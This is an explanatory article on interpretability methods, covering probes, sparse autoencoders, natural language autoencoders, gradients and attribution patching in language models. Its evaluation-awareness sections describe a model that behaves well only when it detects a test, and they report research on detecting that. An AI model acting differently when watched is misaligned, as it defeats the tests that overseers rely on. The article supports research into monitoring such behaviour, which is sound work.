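# Causal Influence and Encoded Content in Neural Network Directions

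## Directions inside a network and the two claims made about them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, which pass only numbers from one to the next. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, try to attach meanings to those numbers. Much of their work concerns directions, which are combinations of the numbers that seem to go with a concept, such as the sentiment of a film review or the harmfulness of a request. They make two kinds of claim about a direction. One is that an observer can recover the concept by measuring along it. The other is that moving the numbers along it changes the network's output. Either claim can be true without the other, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

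### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what the layers do with it. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added since. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's step as

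h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. Attn is the attention part of the layer, which moves information between token positions, and h′_ℓ is the stream just after attention adds its output. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, information stays there until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything still depends on it.

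After the last layer, one more matrix converts the activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers who describe an effect on "the output" usually mean a change in a logit or in behaviour that spans many tokens, such as refusing a request.

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. There is little reason to expect each number to stand for a concept. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The individual axes therefore have no special standing, and a concept may just as well correspond to a direction that combines hundreds of them, which is why researchers study directions.

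A direction is a vector, v, with as many entries as the activation. An activation h is measured along v by the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.5, 0, −1), then h · v = 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. Adding a multiple of v to the activation moves it along v, giving h + αv, which for α = 2 is (4, 1, 0). A vector used to measure activations is called a reading direction, and a vector used to move them is called a writing direction.

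It is mathematically possible to use one vector both to detect a concept and to change its effect on behaviour, and researchers often assume that a single vector can do both. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes the usual view, in which a positive amount of the concept's direction in an activation indicates that the concept is present, and raising or lowering that amount strengthens or weakens the concept's effect on behaviour. Refusal is the best-known case. To find the refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over prompts that it refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts that it should answer. Barez and colleagues describe how the dot product with this vector measures how far an activation lies along the refusal direction, and how intervening along the same vector can strongly alter how often the model refuses.

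This practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. The hypothesis holds for some concepts but not all. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures.

### Two claims, and the one people usually want

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the literature on this hypothesis conflates a claim about what an activation contains with a claim about what the rest of the network does with it. Under the survey's definition of the first claim, a model linearly represents a concept at a given place in the network, for a given set of inputs, if some weights W and offset b exist such that Wh + b predicts the concept with an average error no larger than a stated tolerance, where h is the activation at that place. Information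 that meets this definition is called encoded content, or decodable information. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels.

Whether linear probes can read the state of a board game from a network can depend on which concept they are trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in the network's internal representation of the board were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. With the same network and games, probes trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 per cent.

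The second claim about a direction v is that it influences the network's output. Its influence is the change f(h + αv) − f(h) caused by adding αv to the activation h, where f is the part of the network that computes the output from h. For very small α, the rate of change is the dot product of v with the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of h.

Neither claim implies the other, because only the definition of encoded content involves a concept and only the definition of influence involves an output.

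Beyond influence and encoding, people usually want to know whether the network uses the encoded content, meaning that the content affects the output because of the information it carries about the concept. Suppose a probe finds that an activation encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the network uses that information, switching it from singular to plural should change the coming "is" to "are". Garbled text would show only that the activation influences the output. Lee and colleagues' second definition requires that, under a specified intervention on the activation, the output change in the way that a change in the concept would predict. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as a structure that predicts a concept and is also causally relevant to it. A probe alone can't show that a direction is a feature in this sense, because it doesn't test causal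 relevance.

A direction may encode information that the model does not use. Researchers have used probes to recover sentence structure from the residual stream, and even the correct answer when the model went on to state a wrong one. *What do your logits know?* (2026), which reviews such findings, concludes that the stream holds much more information than the next-token prediction expresses, and that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that the presence of usable information does not show that the system uses it.

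### A network of three numbers

A network small enough to check by hand shows that either claim can be true of a direction without the other. A concept z takes the value +1 or −1, each half of the time. The network's activation consists of three numbers, (A, B, C) = (z, 0, z), and its output is y = C + 2B.

| Number | Value | Accuracy of a probe for z | Gradient of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z | 100% | 0 |
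| B | always 0 | 50% (chance) | 2 |
| C | z | 100% | 1 |

The gradient of y with respect to (A, B, C) is (0, 2, 1), so raising A by one leaves y unchanged, raising B by one adds 2, and raising C by one adds 1. A probe can recover z perfectly from A or C alone, but a probe on B can do no better than guessing because B is zero on every input. A therefore encodes z but has no influence on y, B has the most influence but encodes nothing, and C both encodes z and influences y. The network also uses what C encodes, since replacing C's value with its value on an input with the opposite z changes y to the output for that input.

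Watching the network run cannot distinguish A from C. The concept z drives A, C and the output y, and all three are equal on every input, so A correlates perfectly with y even though it has no effect on y. Observation also cannot reveal B's influence, because B stays constant unless an experimenter changes it.

A probe with access to all three numbers does not resolve this either. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (½, 0, ½) and (1, 5, 0) all return z exactly, the last because B is zero on all the data, so its weight makes no difference. The four are equally good as reading directions, but when each is used as a writing direction and added once to the activation, they raise y by 0, 1, ½ and 10 respectively. A penalty on large weights, common in practice, would favour (½, 0, ½), which places half its weight on the number that has no effect on the output.

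*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar example. The network takes three integers i, j and k, computes i + j, i + j + k and k in its hidden layer, and passes only i + j + k to the output. A probe can read i + j and k perfectly from the hidden layer, although neither of these hidden values affects the output.

Geiger and colleagues also showed that measuring a part's influence can fail to reveal what it encodes. A second network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by first computing two hidden numbers, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a method of attribution (estimating how much each internal part contributed to one output), gives both hidden numbers a score of 7. These scores are correct, since each number contributes 7 to the total of 14, but they don't show that one number holds the sum of the first pair and the other the sum of the second. A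 single score per part can express how much that part matters but not what it encodes, and Geiger and colleagues do not count this as a defect of integrated gradients.

### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about network internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three rungs of causal questions: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

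At the associational level, a researcher records a layer's activations on many prompts, notes whether the model refused each one, and tests whether the activation h predicts the refusal y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the activation and the refusal, in which case the activation could predict refusal without causing it.

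In an interventional study, researchers overwrite the activation with a chosen value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare refusal rates with and without the change. Pearl's notation for this is p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks that the experimenter set the value. A difference justifies the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the refusal mechanism, since other routes may exist, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply where it should refuse. It also does not establish what the direction encodes, since B would easily pass an interventional test.

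The counterfactual rung concerns a single case. Given one prompt on which a jailbreak worked, what change to the activation would have made the model refuse? The answer supports a claim only about that run, and extending the claim to other prompts requires further argument.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most work claiming to reach the counterfactual rung does not reach it. In their view, a true counterfactual requires a structural model, which is used to infer the background factors behind the observed run, change one variable, and recompute with those factors held fixed. For example, they ask what a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have produced if its fifth-layer activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". Patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, makes this change, but they argue that it lacks the required structural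 model.

This seems too strict for the narrow question. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network itself as the structural model, with the input as the only outside factor and the layers as its equations. There is no hidden noise, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention give one definite output. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation, with any random choice of tokens held fixed, therefore answers the narrow question. The rerun cannot settle what the model would have written had it placed the tower in Rome unless we know that the swap changed the location and nothing else. That is a question about the concept, and so about used content, and answering it does require the extra assumptions that Joshi and colleagues ask for.

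Gradients are a second point of dispute. Joshi and colleagues class gradient-based attribution as associational, because nobody intervenes on the process that generates the data. Geiger and colleagues read a gradient as the limit of ever smaller interventions, in which one raises a number by ε, divides the resulting change in output by ε, and lets ε shrink. Their reading fits gradients taken at activations better, because the gradient (0, 2, 1) distinguishes A from C, which no amount of passive observation could do. Gradients still call for caution, because each one describes only the effect of tiny changes at one input. In a real network, unlike the three-number one, the gradient can be quite different at the next input or after a larger step.

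In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5 per cent could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The figure falls to 47 per cent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted. Both figures are rough, because language models did most of the annotation and agreed with one another only moderately. They describe wording, not whether the findings are right. About one claim in eight was worded two rungs above its method, typically because it used "encodes" to describe a probe's result. Joshi and colleagues put that verb on the counterfactual rung, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe succeeded, which is all that encoded content requires. Readers therefore have to check the method to find out which meaning a sentence such as "the model encodes deception" has.

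## How probes and feature dictionaries read content

When researchers write that a model encodes something, their evidence usually comes from a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They train a probe to find a direction that tracks a chosen concept. They train an SAE on activations alone, which produces a long list of directions, and then have to work out which concepts those directions correspond to. Newer methods turn an activation into an English description without using directions.

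### Training a probe

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it is being tested would still pass. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used a fairly standard procedure to train probes for evaluation awareness on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The work begins with labelled examples. Devbunova took evaluation prompts from three benchmarks of school and exam questions, and deployment prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with 1,076 prompts of each kind. The benchmark prompts were typically twice as long, so Devbunova sampled the conversations to match their lengths. Otherwise a probe could have succeeded on length alone. The model then processed every prompt, and Devbunova saved the residual stream activation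 at the last token, at ten different layers. For each layer, logistic regression fitted a set of weights w and an offset b that turn an activation h into a probability:

p(evaluation | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Fitting adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The language model does not change. The fitted w is a reading direction because the probe's answer depends only on the dot product w · h.

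The last step is to score the probe on examples not used to fit it. An activation in this model has 4,096 entries, more than the number of prompts, so a linear classifier could fit almost any labelling of the prompts, including a random one. A good fit to those prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe works, and researchers rely on the held-out score. They report it as accuracy or as AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

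A simpler recipe needs no fitting. It is the difference of class means, which also produces the refusal direction:

v = mean(h | evaluation) − mean(h | deployment)

In the three-number network described earlier, the class means are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1), so their difference is v = (2, 0, 2), which points in the same direction as the probe weights (½, 0, ½). Fitted weights and mean differences often point in different directions, however, and this matters most when someone adds the vector to an activation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied the recipe to six datasets at all 80 layers of a model, and compared the resulting probes with random directions and with classifiers given only prompt length or special tokens.

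### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

A high held-out score shows that a function of the chosen form can predict the labels from activations on data like the test data. It does not show why the prediction works.

The probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. If an activation encodes which word the model is processing, a probe can memorise a tag for each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of 45 tags to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. Nothing in English connects a word to its random tag, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. They called this a control task, and they defined selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and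 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate on the real task and more than twenty points more accurate on the random one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

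*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this control task, in which "love" always has the same tag, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the control therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task hardly resembles language. The objection is fair, and it suggests building a control around whatever shortcut the data offer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the step. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average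 AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, so they must use information besides the step's position.

A shuffled-label control cannot show whether a probe reads the target property or another property correlated with it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a very clean control result, with shuffled-label probes at their baseline and nearly all the real probes close to 100 per cent. Probes that read a correlated property could produce the same pattern.

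Devbunova's probes did badly when a prompt's format didn't match its purpose. In the usual training data, evaluation prompts look like exam questions and deployment prompts look like chat. Devbunova had a language model rewrite the ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, and used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test set, as evaluation prompts that look like chat. The table gives the share of each group that the probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

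| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chat | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way had learned to detect layout. When the requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the exam format, it classified almost none of them as evaluation.

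Devbunova takes the right-hand column as a sign that a probe can learn the real concept once format no longer predicts the label. But the probe could instead have learned to tell MuTual from ShareGPT, because the training and test prompts came from the same few datasets. Both probes also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although these are collections of harmful requests written to test models.

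Another safeguard is to match examples in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. Matching removes only anticipated confounds. Some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark, so the direction might track mentions of testing rather than the model's own situation.

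### Building a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. SAEs avoid this by assuming that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and learning the list from unlabelled activations. Barez and colleagues set out the standard design. An encoder computes

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

where σ typically sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has several times as many entries as h, sometimes dozens of times as many, but only a few are above zero on any one input. Each entry is the value of one feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_out z, so that every feature contributes its own column of W_out, multiplied by its value. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, then ĥ = 3d₁₂ + 0.5d₉₀₇, where d₁₂ and d₉₀₇ are their decoder directions.

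Each feature has two vectors. Its row of W_in is a reading direction, which helps determine when the feature is active, and its column of W_out is a writing direction. Training does not force them to be the same, and a feature that detects a concept well may not be good at producing it.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values and pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Counting the active features would express the aim more directly, but the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it gives training nothing to follow. Penalising the sum has side effects. An SAE could cheat by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so designers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also makes features register too weakly even when they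 are clearly present. Two common variants avoid this. Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold and leave values above it alone.

Good reconstruction shows that the list can rebuild activations from a few parts, but Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not show that this is the only such list. A feature can also be zero when its concept is present. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its direction. For example, a feature for dogs might be zero on a passage about poodles.

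### Where feature labels come from

An SAE's features are numbered columns without names. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature's value is highest, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They then test the description on other passages. In detection scoring, a language model is given the description and picks out the passages it expects to activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the language model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

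Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the trained networks scored noticeably higher. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared.

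In randomised networks, features at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

A label can still be accurate when the network is random, because the activations encode which word the network received. The label "the word *river*", for example, can correctly describe one of its features. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned the feature or computes anything with it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a randomised network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

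### Readers that write text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and has to produce the original activation. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

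FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstruction that always equals the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, so training starts with imitation. The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained both copies on the answers, which raised the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for paragraphs that helped the reconstructor reproduce the activation more accurately. The reconstructor trained on the same paragraphs, and a penalty kept them readable. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the objective does not require the text to be true.

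NLA descriptions can still be informative. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. That led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a book's historical period and a blogger's age. It did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text under almost every phrasing of the question.

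A verbaliser is a whole language model, so the worry about probes that learn the task returns in a stronger form. It might infer things that the activation does not encode, or invent them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks:

- They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. As *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the rates, 64 per cent of claims about themes held up, but only 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details.
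- They counted how often a claim recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true.
- They deleted claims one at a time. Losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one on average, but too unevenly to verify any single claim.
- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction barely suffered, which counts against a private code hidden in the wording.

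Their practical advice is to trust themes and repeated claims over isolated details. But the claim-by-claim checks cover only statements about the input, because nobody can look up what a model was thinking. To check descriptions of evaluation awareness, the researchers compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and made test prompts more realistic. The rate at which the descriptions mentioned awareness generally changed as expected, which supports using it for comparisons but not as an absolute measure.

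Later tests found more problems, particularly with the reconstruction score. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA first trained to imitate deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the normal one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of their claims. Yet a judge who saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek, Xia and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved,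 whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the rate of invention roughly flat.

Text can be mostly false and still useful because reconstructing the activation depends mostly on the gist. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one by one in the descriptions from a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) and found that reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. Probes also recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than gist, which suggests that many of the details were never in the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

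Denamganaï (2026) tested this directly on two open models in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Monitors who read the descriptions could usually tell which conversation an activation came from. But when a language-model judge used the descriptions to choose between a true account of the conversation and close false ones, it closed only 12 per cent of the gap between an uninformed baseline and a perfect score for one model, and about 25 per cent for the other. When given the transcript, the judge closed at least 92 per cent of the gap.

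Training can reduce invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims, and accuracy rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive.

It is less clear whether better training would help with facts about the model's own processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that this score did not improve after early training, and suggest that activations may hold little such information. But Denamganaï found that in both models a linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

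## How gradients, attribution and patching measure influence

Probes, SAEs and natural language autoencoders recover content from an activation, but they don't test whether the output depends on that content. To measure influence, researchers change the activation and rerun the rest of the network, or use derivatives to estimate what the change would do. These methods can give very different numbers for the same direction on the same prompt.

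### Gradients and Jacobians

Take one prompt and one output number, y = f(h), such as the logit of "Paris", where h is again an activation and f the part of the network that follows it. If h has d entries, the gradient, which lists how fast y changes with each of them, is

∇y = (∂y/∂h₁, ∂y/∂h₂, …, ∂y/∂h_d)

A small move v changes y by about ∇y · v, where ∇y is the gradient of y. A backward pass computes the whole gradient at once by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input.

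If there are several outputs, each has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, J, whose entry in row i and column j is ∂y_i/∂h_j. Then

f(h + v) ≈ f(h) + Jv

Suppose y₁ = h₁h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + 3h₂, and the activation is h = (2, 1). The rows of the Jacobian J are then (1, 2) and (1, 3). For the small move v = (0.1, 0.1), the estimate Jv is (0.3, 0.4) and the true change is (0.31, 0.4). For v = (1, 1), Jv is (3, 4) and the true change is (4, 4). The estimate for y₂ is exact at any distance because y₂ is linear. Since y₁ is a product of h₁ and h₂, its gradient changes along the move, and Jv misses this because it uses only the gradient at h.

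Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output, but a single pass gives the gradient of any weighted sum of the outputs, w · y, which equals wᵀJ. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, used this shortcut to find the words in a prompt to which a prediction is most sensitive. Their outputs are the entries of the model's final activation, and J_t is the Jacobian with respect to the input vector of token t. The token's score is

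influence_t = ‖wᵀJ_t‖

A token's score is the most that a tiny change to its vector could move the final activation along a direction w, per unit of change. If w is the row of the output matrix for some target token, the score measures how sensitive that token's logit is to the change. Liu and colleagues also used the direction along which a small move most changes the whole next-token distribution, and the direction of the final activation. The length of that activation controls how confident the prediction is. In one example, a Llama model's logit for "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and its logit for "conservative" was most sensitive to "the South".

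### Sensitivity, contribution and measured effect

A gradient measures sensitivity, the change in the output per unit of change in the activation, whatever the activation's size. Contribution scores take the size into account. The simplest, gradient × activation, multiplies each entry's gradient by its value. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction but uses "saliency" for contribution. A measured effect comes from ablating or patching the activation and rerunning the network.

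All three can differ even in a network with only two internal numbers, a and b, and the output

y = min(a, 1) + 5b

On the prompt of interest, a = 2 and b = 0, so y = 1. On a second prompt, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

| Measure on the first prompt | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of setting it to zero | −1 | 0 |
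| Effect of patching in its value from the second prompt | −0.5 | +2 |

When y = min(a, 1) and a is above 1, setting a to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0, so a supplies the entire output. But the gradient of y with respect to a is 0, because y is flat wherever a is above 1, and so gradient × activation is also 0. This flattening is called saturation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) works through the same example.

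In contrast, b has a large gradient but is inactive on this prompt, so it contributes nothing and ablating it has no effect. Yet patching in its value from the second prompt raises y by 2. Like b, all but a few SAE features are inactive on any one input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline h′, often all zeros, to the actual activation h:

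IG_i = (h_i − h′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂h_i dα

In the example, a goes from 0 to 2. Its gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the score for a is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all the entries add up to f(h) − f(h′), a property called completeness.

Large networks saturate too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an experiment in which an image classifier's input pixel values were multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1. In the deepest layer measured, which has 50,176 neurons, the activation hardly changed direction once α passed 0.6 (its cosine distance from the full-image activation was below 0.01). A gradient taken at the full image describes the network's behavior only in this saturated range.

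Scores that satisfy completeness can still fail to predict the effect of removing one part. If y = ab and both a and b equal 1, setting either one to 0 lowers y by 1, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each a score of ½. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argues that removal better describes the effect of each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better describes the effect of several together. It also proves that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods it compares can produce scores that add up to the effect of removal for every possible set of features, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions.

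How much these differences matter in practice depends on the network and on what one is scoring. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, challenged the assumption that sensitivity is the same as importance, finding that gradients do not necessarily pick out the features that matter to a prediction. Liu and colleagues obtained results that look more favourable to sensitivity. They replaced the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of a prompt's tokens with zero vectors and combined the falls in the correct next word's log-probability into one figure. With Llama-3.2 3B on passages whose last word depends on distant context, the figure was −0.23 for randomly chosen tokens, −0.67 for integrated gradients, −1.12 for gradient × input and −1.16 to −1.17 for their three sensitivity scores. On German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B, however, integrated gradients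 tied with the best of the three sensitivity scores and clearly beat the other two.

The two findings are compatible. Every token in a prompt has a non-zero input vector, so a ranking of tokens has nothing like b, the inactive number with the largest gradient. A ranking of SAE features by gradient alone would include many inactive features like b. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as local and linear, closer to integrated gradients than to an intervention such as patching.

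### Attribution patching against real patching

Patching is expensive because each component needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let n(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, n(x′) its activation on a contrasting prompt, and L the output measure. Then

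patching effect = L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

attribution patching = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on x

The second line is ∇y · v again, where v is the change the patch makes. Computing it for all the components takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

In the two-number network, attribution patching estimates the effect of b exactly (0.4 × 5 = 2). For a, it gives (0.5 − 2) × 0 = 0, although the real effect is −0.5. Patching in the other direction puts a = 2 into the second prompt. The gradient there is 1, so the estimate is 1.5, but the real effect is 0.5. Saturation can therefore make the estimate too small or too large, depending on which prompt the gradient is computed on.

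Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components in the Pythia language models. One is saturation in attention, where a softmax sets how much weight each earlier token receives. When nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes to the softmax's inputs have almost no effect, but a full patch can move the weight elsewhere. To correct for this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows it.

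Linear estimates can also go wrong through cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 5 per cent too large, at −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025, one-twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

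Attention can also make gradients understate influence. If two earlier tokens supply nearly the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to the score is then close to zero, even when the output is very sensitive to the attention weight itself. It proposes changing the backward pass to compensate. *RelP* (2025) also replaces the ordinary gradient in the attribution patching formula, using coefficients from rules for passing an output's score back through the layers.

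Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. It ran from 7 to 69 per cent. Most of the error came from curvature, the change in the gradient as the activation moves, which they write as

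error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change made by the patch and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The curvature that matters belongs to the whole network downstream of the component. Correcting with the curvature of the patched neuron alone was worse than no correction.

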